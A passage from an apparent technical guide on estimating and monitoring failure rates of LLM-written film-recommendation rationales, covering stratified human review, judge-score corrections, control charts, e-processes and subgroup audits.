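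Nearly all of that uncertainty (97% of the variance, the squared standard error) comes from the passed group. One more bad rationale among the 150 passed would have raised the estimate by 633, compared with 33 for one more among the flagged. Three bad rationales are also too few for the usual approximation to work well. An exact interval for the passed group alone runs from about 400 to 5,400.

The operator can reduce the error by moving reviews to the passed group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical rule, Neyman allocation, which makes each group's share of the reviews proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where N_h is the group's size and p_h is the proportion being estimated in it. This gives 5,000 × 0.49 = 2,450 for the flagged group and 95,000 × 0.14 = 13,300 for the passed group, so about 47 of the 300 reviews should go to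 flagged rationales and 253 to passed ones.

The table compares this split with others, assuming that the true shares of bad rationales are 60% and 2%.

| Selection | Flagged | Passed | Standard error of the total | Bad rationales found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 15 | about 285 | 1,250 | 15 |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 15 | 285 | 1,010 | 15 |
| Stratified, most precise | 47 | 253 | 910 | 33 |
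| Stratified, equal | 150 | 150 | 1,100 | 93 |
| Stratified, reverse of the most precise | 253 | 47 | 1,950 | 153 |
| Targeted, flagged only | 300 | 0 | no estimate | 180 |

An operator who wants examples of failures to repair would choose the reverse of the most precise split. The operator would then find more than four times as many bad rationales, but the standard error would more than double. The extra examples would also all be of kinds the judge can already detect.

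The most precise split depends on failure rates that the operator knows only from earlier reviews. The best number of flagged rationales to review would be about 80 if 0.5% of passed rationales were bad, and about 32 if 5% were bad. Mistakes of this size reduce precision only slightly. Reviewing 80 flagged rationales when 47 would be best raises the standard error from 910 to about 940.

### Selecting by the judge's own uncertainty

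An operator without earlier reviews could use the judge's confidence instead. If the judge gives a rationale a probability s of being bad, s(1 − s) measures the judge's uncertainty, and the operator can review more of the rationales where it is high. The software library GLIDE, described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), includes a sampler of this kind. This sampler gives the most precise estimates if the uncertainty score tracks the judge's actual errors.

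Liu and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They took datasets in which people had already labelled every item and hid the labels. They then revealed only the labels for items that a sampling method selected, and compared each estimate with the true average. One dataset, AttributedQA, contains 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, and people labelled each answer by whether the cited evidence supports it. The budget was 250 labels per system.

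Dividing the labels by the judge's uncertainty, rather than in proportion to stratum size, lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) for 13 of the 19 systems. The change ranged from a fall of 49.5% to a rise of 71.7%. In the best case, the human labels didn't vary within the five lowest-scoring strata, so labels were more useful in the other strata. In the worst case, the judge's scores rated every answer in the top stratum as almost certain to have support, but people found support for only 77% of them. The method cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, although much of the uncertainty was still in that stratum.

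An overconfident judge causes the same problem with rationales, because reviewers are less likely to see the bad ones it passes. Selecting items one by one can worsen the problem. If a confidently passed rationale with a 1 in 10,000 chance of review is selected and found to be bad, it adds 10,000 to the estimated total, twice the true figure in the example. Setting a minimum selection probability for every rationale limits this.

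Liu and colleagues recommend that most teams start more simply, by sorting the items into strata by score, sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, and taking the weighted average of the human labels. On three datasets of human preferences between two answers, sampling without score strata had a mean squared error 7 to 62% higher than this method. A more complex active-sampling method beat the simple one for only four of the 19 AttributedQA systems. Learning the best split from a first batch of labels helped on most of those systems, but when the team pooled that batch with the later labels in the ordinary way, intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only 88 to 94% of the time.

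### Judge scores on everything, human labels on a random part

The judge's verdicts can also enter the calculation itself. The operator starts with the average verdict over the whole output, then corrects it by the average error that people find in a random sample:

estimated failure rate = (share of all N rationales flagged) + (average of human label − judge verdict over the n reviewed)

Both the label and the verdict are 1 for bad and 0 for good. Suppose a plain random sample of 300 contains seven bad rationales that the judge passed and four good ones that it flagged. The average error is (7 − 4)/300, or 1 percentage point, so the estimate is 5% + 1% = 6%.

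This is a two-stage estimator in which the judge scores every rationale and people then label some of them. Kim's version also allows unequal selection probabilities, weighting each human-minus-judge difference by 1/π_i. Such estimators usually require either a correct model of the missing labels or correct probabilities of observing them. Here the operator sets those probabilities, so even a useless judge would make the estimate less precise but not biased.

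Machine-learning researchers know the method as prediction-powered inference (PPI), after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces its logic to model-assisted survey sampling, which statisticians developed in the 1980s and early 1990s. As *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) explains, a refinement named PPI++ tunes how much of the judge's prediction to use. The estimate becomes

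(failure rate in the human sample) + λ × (share flagged in the whole output − share flagged in the human sample)

With λ = 1 this is the estimator above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. In the running example, 300 human labels alone give a standard error of 1,250 bad rationales. Full correction (λ = 1) lowers it to about 1,140, and the best weight (λ = 0.58) lowers it to about 1,010.

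That last figure is also the standard error for proportional stratification in the table. If every item in a stratum has the same verdict from the judge, the judge's average in the sample equals its average in the stratum, so there is nothing left to correct. Applied to the 150 flagged and 150 passed rationales, the two-stage formula gives 5,000 − 2,000 + 1,900 = 4,900, as before. Finer scores leave slightly more to gain. After Liu and colleagues divided items into ten score strata, even the best possible linear correction lowered the mean squared error by only 1.0 to 5.3%. An operator can therefore use the scores mainly to choose the sample or mainly to correct the estimate, but should not expect to get the full benefit of both.

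Stratifying by something other than the score can help more. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows that when an estimate already uses an automated judge's scores, stratifying improves it if the judge's average error differs between strata. Suppose the judge is too strict on documentaries and too lenient on comedy. Splitting the sample by genre then improves the estimate even if both genres have the same failure rate. The best allocation of reviews also changes, because more should go to the strata where the judge's errors vary most, which may not be the strata with the most failures.

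### How many human labels a judge can replace

Kim turns the two-stage estimator into a planning formula. Let n* be the number of human labels that would give the wanted precision without a judge, N the number of items the judge scores, and ρ² the share of the variance in human labels that the judge's scores explain. The number of human labels still needed, n, then satisfies

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²)]

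The 1 in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people labelled all N items. The rest is the uncertainty added by relying on the judge for the items they didn't label. By this formula, if the judge explains 70% of the variance and scores 2,000 items, 65 human labels give the same precision as 200 without the judge. If it scores only 400 items, matching that precision takes 93 human labels.

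Scoring more items has limited value. As N grows, n approaches a floor of n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 labels here, so even scoring millions of items would save only five more labels. A weak judge saves few labels to begin with. To match 100 human labels with a judge whose scores explain 10% of the variance, people must label 95 items if the judge scores 200, and 92 if it scores 400. With a judge whose scores explain 80%, the same doubling lowers the number from 33 to 25.

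The judge in the running example is right on 96% of rationales but explains only about 34% of the variance. When nearly all rationales are good, a judge can be right most of the time and still be little help in identifying the bad ones. By Kim's formula, combining 300 human labels with this judge's 100,000 verdicts gives about as precise an estimate as 456 human labels alone.

Kim also calculates how many labels stratifying saves when the judge is better on some kinds of item than others. Suppose the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group of 500 items and 30% in another group of 500. Matching the precision of 200 human labels then takes 94 labels, 33 from the easier group and 61 from the harder one. A poor split needs 195 for the same precision, and a uniform sampling rate needs about 101. Across the cases in the paper, stratifying saved at most 12.9% compared with uniform sampling,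 when the judge explained 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other. At 60% and 30%, it saved just over 2%.

These savings assume that human labels vary equally in each group. Labels for flagged and passed rationales vary by very different amounts, so the most precise split in the running example needs about 19% fewer reviews than a proportional one for the same precision.

A bigger concern is that the operator has to estimate ρ² in a pilot, and a small or unrepresentative pilot can make the judge look better than it is. If the operator plans for a ρ² of 70% and the true value is 50%, those 65 labels give the precision of about 126 labels rather than 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The formula also assumes the human labels are correct, so it doesn't account for reviewers who miss faults or disagree about what counts as one.

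### Correcting for the judge's catch and false-flag rates

A different correction needs no human labels from the current week, provided that the operator knows how often the judge errs. The judge flags a share p of the output, made up of bad rationales it catches and good ones it flags by mistake. If θ is the failure rate, c the catch rate and f the false-flag rate, then

p = cθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (p − f) / (c − f)

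Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. Suppose the judge has a catch rate of 60% and a false-flag rate of 2% on the operator's human-labelled benchmark. If the judge flags 5% of the output, the corrected failure rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or 5.2%.

The benchmark may contain a far higher share of bad texts than the live output. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased in that case, as long as the judge's catch and false-flag rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased. On a benchmark that is 54% bad, like Netflix's, this judge would flag only about 33% of texts, and adding that 21-point gap to the live figure would give a failure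 rate of 26% instead of 5%. Labels for the two-stage estimator have to come from a random sample of the output being evaluated.

However, the Rogan–Gladen correction is a poor use of fresh labels. If the operator used 300 random reviews to estimate the judge's two error rates and then applied the formula, the standard error in the running example would be about 1,700 bad rationales, compared with 1,250 for just counting the bad ones in the same 300. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone gave the more precise estimate for all seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the judge GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that the correction gave the more precise estimate.

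The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers to estimate how often two reviewers' items were similar. The judge's error rates came from 164 labelled pairs, in which it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. According to the study, the result depends on those rates holding across the full set.

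A judge's error rates often don't hold when the model being judged changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judges by c − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. On mathematics, the scores were 0.52 and 0.40. Because the formula divides by c − f, any mistake in the rates has a larger effect when the judge is weak. In one biology comparison, reusing one model's error rates for the other led to a confident finding that the better model was worse. An operator who changes the rationale generator runs the same risk if they correct the new generator's results with the old one's error rates.

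### When the error rates are uncertain

If the operator knows only a range for each error rate, the formula gives a range for the failure rate. Suppose the catch rate is between 50 and 70% and the false-flag rate is between 1 and 3%. If the judge flags 5% of rationales, the failure rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.2%. If the false-flag rate could be as high as 5%, the lower end would be zero, since every flag could be false. This calculation assumes that the two rates are unrelated. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that evidence about a test often links its two error rates, and that ignoring the link makes the range unnecessarily wide.

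Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead look for a single best estimate, the combination of failure rate, catch rate and false-flag rate that makes the human labels and judge verdicts most probable. Their method lets the catch and false-flag rates vary only within limits set by the human labels, which stops a few odd labels from pulling the estimate to an implausible value. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also stratified by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were few. In exchange, the method introduces some bias, and if the limits are wrong, more data won't remove it.

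Their analysis also shows that when failures are rare, an error in the false-flag rate matters much more than one in the catch rate, because the false-flag rate applies to nearly the whole output. In the running example, a false-flag rate of 3% instead of 2% lowers the corrected failure rate from 5.2% to 3.5%. Changing the catch rate by one point moves the corrected rate by only about a tenth of a point. An operator using this correction therefore needs many labelled good rationales as well as bad ones.

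Sometimes the operator only has to show that the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a maximum share of flags and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the judge. If the limit is 6% and the judge's error rates are known to be exactly those in the running example, the output passes if the judge flags less than about 5.5% of rationales. If the operator has estimated those rates from 300 random labels, only about 15 of them for bad rationales, the threshold drops to about 3.8%. A week with 5% flagged would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

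### Guidance on the number and choice of labels

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives practical rules based on several million simulated tests, and a Python package, evalstats, that applies them. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition under comparison, such as each version of a prompt. The package reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. The judge should explain at least 40% of the variance in the human labels. At 40%, each label is worth about one and a half labels without the judge. A judge that explains less than 20% isn't worth using. These figures rest on the same formula as Kim's, rearranged to give the effective number of labels.

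Thirty labels are too few to measure rare failures reliably. At a failure rate of 4.9%, a random sample of 30 contains no bad rationales 22% of the time. The judge in the running example disagrees with people about 3.9% of rationales, so 30 labels would show no disagreement about 30% of the time, and the correction would then treat the judge as perfect. For such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one false flag and one miss, and disclosing them.

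The correction is valid only if the labeled items are chosen at random and the judge is tuned on separate data. Even adjusting the judge's prompt after reading a few disagreements counts as tuning. A judge tuned on the labeled items fits them better than the rest of the output, so the correction comes out too small. An operator who re-tunes the judge on each week's failures can therefore use last week's labels either to tune the judge or to measure the new version, but not both.

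The correction is needed even when the automated judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with pass-or-fail labels, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, usually described as almost perfect agreement, still led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time when the analysis used its raw verdicts, against a target of 5%. A judge can agree closely with people overall and still be biased toward one of the versions under comparison. Arawjo illustrates this with synthetic data on an AI tool that helps people practise job interviews and gives them written feedback. A judge that rewards length scored feedback from two versions of the tool's prompt, and the raw scores showed no difference between them. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the version that produced shorter, plainer feedback was ahead by 1.4 points out of 25.

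### A correct average can hide a blind spot

All of these methods estimate an average. If the labels come from a random sample, the average will be right even when the judge misses every failure of a particular kind, so the average won't show that the judge is missing them.

Suppose that half of the 2,000 rationales for holiday romances are bad and the judge passes all of the bad ones, so that they make up 1,000 of the 1,900 bad rationales it passed. The estimate and its standard error are still 4,900 and 1,100. Of the three bad rationales that reviewers found among the passed ones, one or two would probably be for holiday romances, too few to reveal a pattern.

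Correcting the slice separately with the judge's overall error rates makes the estimate worse. Among holiday romances, the judge flags only about 21 rationales, or 1% of the slice, and all of them are good. Because 1% is below the judge's overall false-flag rate of 2.1%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a negative failure rate, which analysts usually report as zero, although the true rate in the slice is 50%.

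Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a real food-ordering chatbot with this problem. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Because the gate flagged nothing, the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero. In a later set of 220 conversations, the underlying LLM judge had written notes about suspected faults in 125, but its scoring form had no category for mistakes such as a wrong shopping cart, and the gate didn't use its scores. This is a company's study of its own product, and the failure arose partly because the judge's scores weren't connected to the gate, but no statistical correction could have recovered the defects from the gate's output.

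A judge can also do well overall but fail on one subset. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), one judge passed an overall test on 485 tasks, but on one subset it clearly sided with the reference answer in only 58 of 154 calls. It gave a neutral verdict in most of the others.

The choice of sample affects whether reviewers see such a slice at all. With the most precise split, 47 flagged and 253 passed, the chance of reading at least one of the 1,000 bad holiday romances is 93%. It falls to 80% with an equal split and 39% with the reverse split, and it is zero if reviewers read only flagged rationales. Here, estimation and discovery both require reading many rationales that the judge has passed.

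Stratifying by genre helps a little more. With 50 genres of equal size and six reviews in each, reviewers would see exactly six holiday romances every week, and the chance of finding at least three bad ones would rise from 58% under plain random sampling to 66%. But this works only if the fault is concentrated in a category that the operator defined in advance. If it depends on something else, such as a viewing history missing from the prompt, the bad rationales will be spread across all 50 genres, and stratifying by genre won't help reviewers find the cause.

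## Sequential statistics and simulations: when a measurement should trigger human review

A good trigger rarely goes off because of chance variation in the weekly sample, but goes off for a real fault before the fault has produced thousands of bad rationales. The two measures of its performance are how often it gives a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real fault.

### Five signals a trigger can watch

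The failure rate in the human sample measures quality most directly. But it reacts slowly because the sample has only 300 texts, it barely changes when failures are confined to a small group of texts, and it misses any fault that reviewers can't recognise.

Judge scores cover every rationale and reflect changes quickly. Suppose the judge has a catch rate of 60% and a false-flag rate of 2%, as before. In a normal week, with 2% of rationales bad, it flags about 3.2% of the output. If the failure rate rises to 3%, it flags about 3.7%. With 100,000 verdicts, that increase is about ten times the typical chance variation, so the operator would see it in the first week. But the same increase would occur if the rationales stayed the same and the judge's false-flag rate rose from 2% to 2.6%. If the extra 1,000 bad rationales were all of a kind the judge passes, it would flag about 20 fewer texts than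 the usual 3,200 or so.

Disagreement between the judge and the reviewers can reveal faults of that kind. This judge normally disagrees with reviewers on about 8 of the 300 sampled texts, and passing 1,000 bad rationales would add about three disagreements. However, this signal is as slow as the human sample, and it misses faults that both pass. It also doesn't show whether the generator or the judge has changed.

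*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell changes in the generator from changes in the judge. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside a fixed set of human-labelled texts, called anchors, and the current judge keeps re-scoring them. The generator can't affect these texts, so if the judge's verdicts on them move away from the human labels, the judge has changed. This matters because the company that supplies a judge model can update it without telling anyone. Anchors only reveal changes on the kinds of text they include, so a judge that got worse at assessing rationales for documentaries would look stable if the set contained none.

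The operator can also watch the inputs, such as the mix of genres, the length of viewing histories or the share of film records with missing fields. This needs no labels and may give a warning before anyone has seen a bad text. However, inputs often change harmlessly, as when holiday films arrive every November. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make this objection to methods that only look for statistical changes. Watching inputs also misses faults caused by a new model or prompt when the inputs stay the same.

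Users can complain about any text they see, and about faults that the guidelines don't mention. But most people who see an odd sentence under a film will probably scroll on. Viewers can notice an invented viewing history, but they can't tell when a plausible rationale gives a false cause for the recommendation. A patient may not know enough to question a false claim about a drug. The number of complaints also depends on how many people use the service and how easy it is to complain, so a week with few complaints is weak evidence that the rationales are good.

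### A control chart for the weekly sample

A control chart plots a measurement over time, together with limits that chance variation will rarely cross. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the normal value. If reviewers check n texts and the normal failure rate is p, the upper limit on the number of bad ones is

np + 3√(np(1 − p))

With 300 reviews and a normal rate of 2%, the average number of bad rationales is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.42. The upper limit is 13.3, so the chart gives an alarm at 14 or more, or about 4.7% of the sample.

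In a normal week, the probability of 14 or more failures is 0.33%, so a false alarm occurs on average once every 306 weeks, or about six years. (The textbook figure for a three-standard-deviation limit is 0.13%, but that assumes a symmetrical bell curve, and counts of rare events have a longer upper tail.) If the failure rate rises to 5%, the probability of an alarm is 64% a week and the average delay is about 1.6 weeks, counting the week of the alarm. If the rate rises only to 3%, the probability is 7% a week and the average delay is 14 weeks, with a one in 20 chance that the delay exceeds 40 weeks.

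Lower triggers give more false alarms and shorter delays:

| Alarm at | False alarm in a normal week | Average time between false alarms | Average delay at 5% | Average delay at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 bad | 4.1% | 24 weeks | 1.1 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| 12 bad | 1.9% | 53 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 13 bad | 0.8% | 123 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 8.3 weeks |
| 14 bad | 0.33% | 306 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 14 weeks |

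The conventional limit of 14 is probably too high here. If the operator responds to each alarm with 300 more reviews, or about 45 hours of reading, false alarms at a trigger of 11 would take about 95 hours a year. But a rise to 3% would last about 11 weeks less on average than with a trigger of 14, which would prevent some 11,000 bad rationales if the operator could fix the fault immediately after the alarm. A trigger of 12, as in the running example, is a reasonable compromise.

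All these figures depend on knowing the normal rate. If the operator estimates it from ten weeks of review that found 60 bad rationales in 3,000, the true rate could easily be 2.3% instead of 2%. A trigger of 14 would then give a false alarm every 95 weeks instead of every 306.

The chart is also slow to detect small systematic failures. With the alarm threshold at 14, the faulty stand-up slice has only a 2% chance of triggering an alarm each week, so the average delay is almost a year.

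### Watching many slices at once

A separate chart for each slice should find such faults sooner, but every extra chart adds false alarms. If 50 independent charts each have a false-alarm rate of 0.33%, at least one will give a false alarm in 15% of weeks.

Splitting the 300 reviews among 50 genres makes this worse, because each genre gets only six. Two bad rationales are then enough to put a genre over its three-standard-deviation limit, and this happens by chance in at least one genre in 25% of weeks.

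As with a plain random sample, three bad rationales in one genre is a safer trigger. It would still go off within about a week and a half on average for a genre in which half the rationales are bad, but it would take more than a year for one in which 10% are bad, five times the normal rate. With so few reviews per slice, the operator can find slices that have failed badly but not those that have become moderately worse.

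Judge verdicts give each genre 2,000 measurements instead of six, so they can reveal much smaller changes. A lower limit on the share of texts the judge flags makes sense, as well as an upper one. Where the judge passes every bad text, as with the holiday romances, an unusually low share may be the only sign of trouble in its scores.

### Why repeated significance tests end in a false alarm

An operator might instead run an ordinary significance test every week and investigate whenever the p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of finding at least as many failures as were observed if the failure rate is still normal. With 300 reviews a week and a normal rate of 2%, this means investigating whenever reviewers find 11 or more failures. The chance of a false alarm is 4.1% in any one week, but the chance of at least one over a year is 1 − (1 − 0.041)^52, or 89%.

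Pooling the weeks into one growing sample and testing the total lowers the risk of a false alarm but doesn't remove it. If an analyst runs a standard 5% test on all the data so far after each of 50 equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking the p-value is certain to reject a true claim eventually. The test allows a 5% risk of error each time it is run. As data accumulate, the pooled rate fluctuates around its true value while the test's margin narrows, and eventually the rate falls outside it.

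A control chart also gives a false alarm eventually, but its users expect this and know roughly how often it will happen. It is a mistake to read "p < 0.05" in week 37 as if no other tests had been run.

### E-processes: betting against the claim that all is well

An e-process limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the operator checks the data. It works like the capital of a gambler who bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 2%. The bets must be fair or unfavourable if the claim is true, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich unless the claim is false.

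In this example, the gambler starts with 1 unit and suspects that the rate has risen to 3%. Each bad rationale multiplies the capital by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each good one multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

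Here is a run of five weeks with 300 reviews each:

| Week | Bad rationales | Week's multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.95 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.85 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 11 | 4.46 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.94 | 27.7 |

The capital passed 20 in week 5, although no week had enough bad rationales to set off a control chart with a trigger of 12. The weekly count averaged 9, the expected number at a failure rate of 3%. If the rate had risen to 5%, one average week, with 15 bad rationales, would have multiplied the capital by about 24.

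This run makes the bet look faster than it usually would be, because the bet began in the same week as the fault. In an ordinary week with six bad rationales, the capital is multiplied by 0.56. After ten such weeks only 0.003 units remain, and at a failure rate of 3% it would take about 13 more weeks to reach 20. One remedy is to divide the starting capital among bets that begin in different weeks. If 1/100 of a unit is placed on each of the next 100 weeks, the bet that starts with the fault has to grow 2,000-fold to reach 20, which takes about 11 weeks at a failure rate of 3%. That is only slightly faster than a control chart with a trigger of 14. But the chart has a 28% chance of at least one false alarm in those 100 weeks, compared with at most 5% for the bets.

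### Adding judge scores to a sequential monitor

The gambler's test above uses only human labels. Zhang and colleagues add automated labels, using the same kind of two-stage estimate that corrects judge scores with a small human sample. Their monitor calculates an upper bound on the error rate under normal conditions and a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every label.

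One experiment tested a monitor on a small language model answering questions from several benchmarks. Each time step provided one human-labelled answer and 15 answers labelled only by another model. From step 200, the questions included some that a larger model had failed to answer correctly. The average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a version that used only the human labels. The automated labels therefore shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 220, or by 12%.

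The alarm came sooner with better judges, at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and step 450 with the strongest. These figures are for a version that learns from recent data how far to rely on the judge. Giving the judge a fixed weight delayed the alarm by 11 to 21 steps. A weak judge can even slow detection, because combining its labels with the human ones widens the range of possible values, and the bounds have to allow for this. In a separate image-classification test, a monitor with no human labels gave no alarm during the experiment, while the other two did.

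For the main experiments, the false-alarm limit was 25% over the monitor's lifetime, which is generous. A stricter limit would have meant longer delays.

The monitor also tracks the average failure rate since deployment, so a long period with few failures can hide a new fault. Suppose a service has had a failure rate of 2% for 50 weeks, and the rate then jumps to 5%. If the operator wants an alarm when the average exceeds 3%, the average won't pass that threshold until 25 weeks after the jump, even if it is measured perfectly. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because they were looking for lasting deterioration, for which retraining or replacing the model might be worth the cost. A weekly review of rationales should use a recent window or restart the average periodically.

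### Choosing which texts people check

If people label only some texts, the operator can use earlier results to choose which ones. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this that gives a valid estimate whenever the operator decides to stop. Several cheap LLM judges score each item as it arrives. The method uses these scores and the human labels so far to predict how uncertain the human verdict is, and it makes human review more likely for items with uncertain verdicts. Every item keeps some minimum probability of review, and weighting corrects for the uneven selection.

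In a test on 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate how often an LLM's preferences matched people's, with an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best competing method needed about 1,100. On news articles labelled by political leaning, the method needed 483 labels and the best competitor 566. On headlines labelled as misinformation or real news, they needed 616 and 742.

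In a simulation with three judges, sending people the items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse than giving every item the same chance of review. Selecting items on which the judges were undecided did about as well as equal chances. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels than equal chances to reach an interval 6 points wide. A human label is useful for the estimate when the human verdict is hard to predict, but judges can disagree about texts that people find easy or agree about texts that divide people.

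The savings may not carry over to rationales. The averages in the three real datasets were between 52 and 62%, where human labels vary a lot. An interval 10 points wide would also be of little use around a failure rate of 2%. Gao and colleagues assume that human labels contain no errors and that the population stays the same. Their method therefore suits an operator who wants a precise estimate for one stable period, such as the first weeks after a release, but it isn't enough on its own to detect drift.

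### Searching for a failing slice

Reviewers looking for a systematic failure rather than an average try one slice of the data, follow up whatever looks suspicious, and stop when they have seen enough. Searching this way invalidates ordinary statistical tests. Zhou and colleagues make such a search valid by treating it as a series of bets.

The auditor tests the claim that every subgroup above a certain size performs well enough. Before each label, the auditor chooses a subgroup to bet against, and may use everything learned so far to choose it, then draws a random item from that subgroup. All the bets use the same capital, so betting against good subgroups lowers it, which replaces a separate correction for testing many subgroups.

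Suppose reviewers test the claim that at most 2% of rationales are bad in every genre, and bet on each review that the rate is 10%. A bad rationale multiplies their capital by 5 and a good one by 0.92. They first check six rationales in each of three genres and find all 18 good, which reduces their capital from 1 unit to 0.22. They then turn to holiday romances, where three of the first four are bad. This raises the capital to 24.8 units, which is enough to trigger an alarm after 22 reviews.

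Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answers 448 graduate-level science questions. They required 85% accuracy in every subgroup that made up at least 5% of the questions, and lowered the accuracy in chemistry by varying amounts. The auditor was a program that predicted from the text of each question where errors were likely, without knowing the question's subject. With at most 250 labels, it found the failing group much more often than audits with a fixed plan, such as sampling all the known groups equally. The best version of the test adjusted the size of its bets and spread them over possible starting points, since an auditor needs time to learn where to look. An auditor who knew the failing group from the start could prove the failure with 15 to 25 labels.

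They also used real data, from an LLM pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from hospital notes. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, such as housing, substance use and family contacts, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline's labels matched the human labels in 88% of comparisons, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% by category and was below the required 83% in 11 of the 28. The program used the text of the notes and the category definitions to learn to concentrate on the weak categories.

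### Why passing a weak audit proves little

These audits place a second bet alongside the first, against the claim that this auditor will eventually find a failing subgroup. If that bet wins, the system passes. A pass shows only that this particular search did not lead to a failing subgroup. In the simulations, the fixed-plan audits often passed systems that did have a failing subgroup. The verdicts were formally correct, but a reader could easily have taken them to mean that the system was sound. The same could happen if reviewers checked only the ten most popular genres, or only texts that the judge had flagged.

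Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass becomes evidence about the whole system if the auditor's strategy, given enough labels, would always end up sampling from a failing subgroup when one exists. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where errors occur can meet this condition. They also prove that no valid test can have any real power to justify a pass before the auditor has used up a preset budget of labels, which was 40 in the main experiments. Stronger auditors needed more labels to pass a good system, because they were better at finding its weakest-looking parts.

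Even a strong audit covers only subgroups above the chosen size. With the 5% minimum from these experiments, an audit could pass even if stand-up comedy, at 1% of the output, or holiday romances, at 2%, had failed. An operator who cares about subgroups this small has to set a lower minimum, and the search will then need more labels.

### When selection hides the fault

A monitor can also fail because the system's own decisions remove the evidence it needs. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, studies teams that release product changes with high automated evaluation scores directly to users and drop those with low scores. Only changes with scores in between get an A/B test, which compares users who have the change with users who don't. Under this rule, nobody measures how users respond to the changes with the highest scores.

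In the simulation, the evaluation works properly for the first six rounds of decisions. From the seventh round, once a change improves the true evaluation result by more than two percentage points, any further improvement makes the change worse for users, as might happen if teams learned to raise the metric without helping users. The team releases about 19 of 150 proposed changes per round without a test. Its rule is meant to keep the share of harmful releases below 10%, but from the seventh round the share is 31%, or about six harmful releases a round.

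One monitor looks for anomalies only in the A/B tests that the team is already running. It detected the break in 1.7% of runs. Another also runs A/B tests on a random 40% of the high-scoring changes. With the same detection method, it detected the break in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 rounds after the break began. False alarms before the break occurred in 2.5% of runs, within the intended 5%. Schultzberg warns that the 5% limit isn't guaranteed, because the simulation kept re-estimating the normal relationship that the detector assumes. The extra tests also reduced harmful releases after the break from 59 to 23 per run.

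The audited items were product changes, each with its own experiment, so the 40% rate can't be used to decide how many rationales to review. But an operator has the same selection problem if its reviewers read only the texts the judge rates with low confidence, which is another reason to include in the weekly review some randomly chosen texts that the judge passed with high confidence.

### What simulated breaks can't show about real ones

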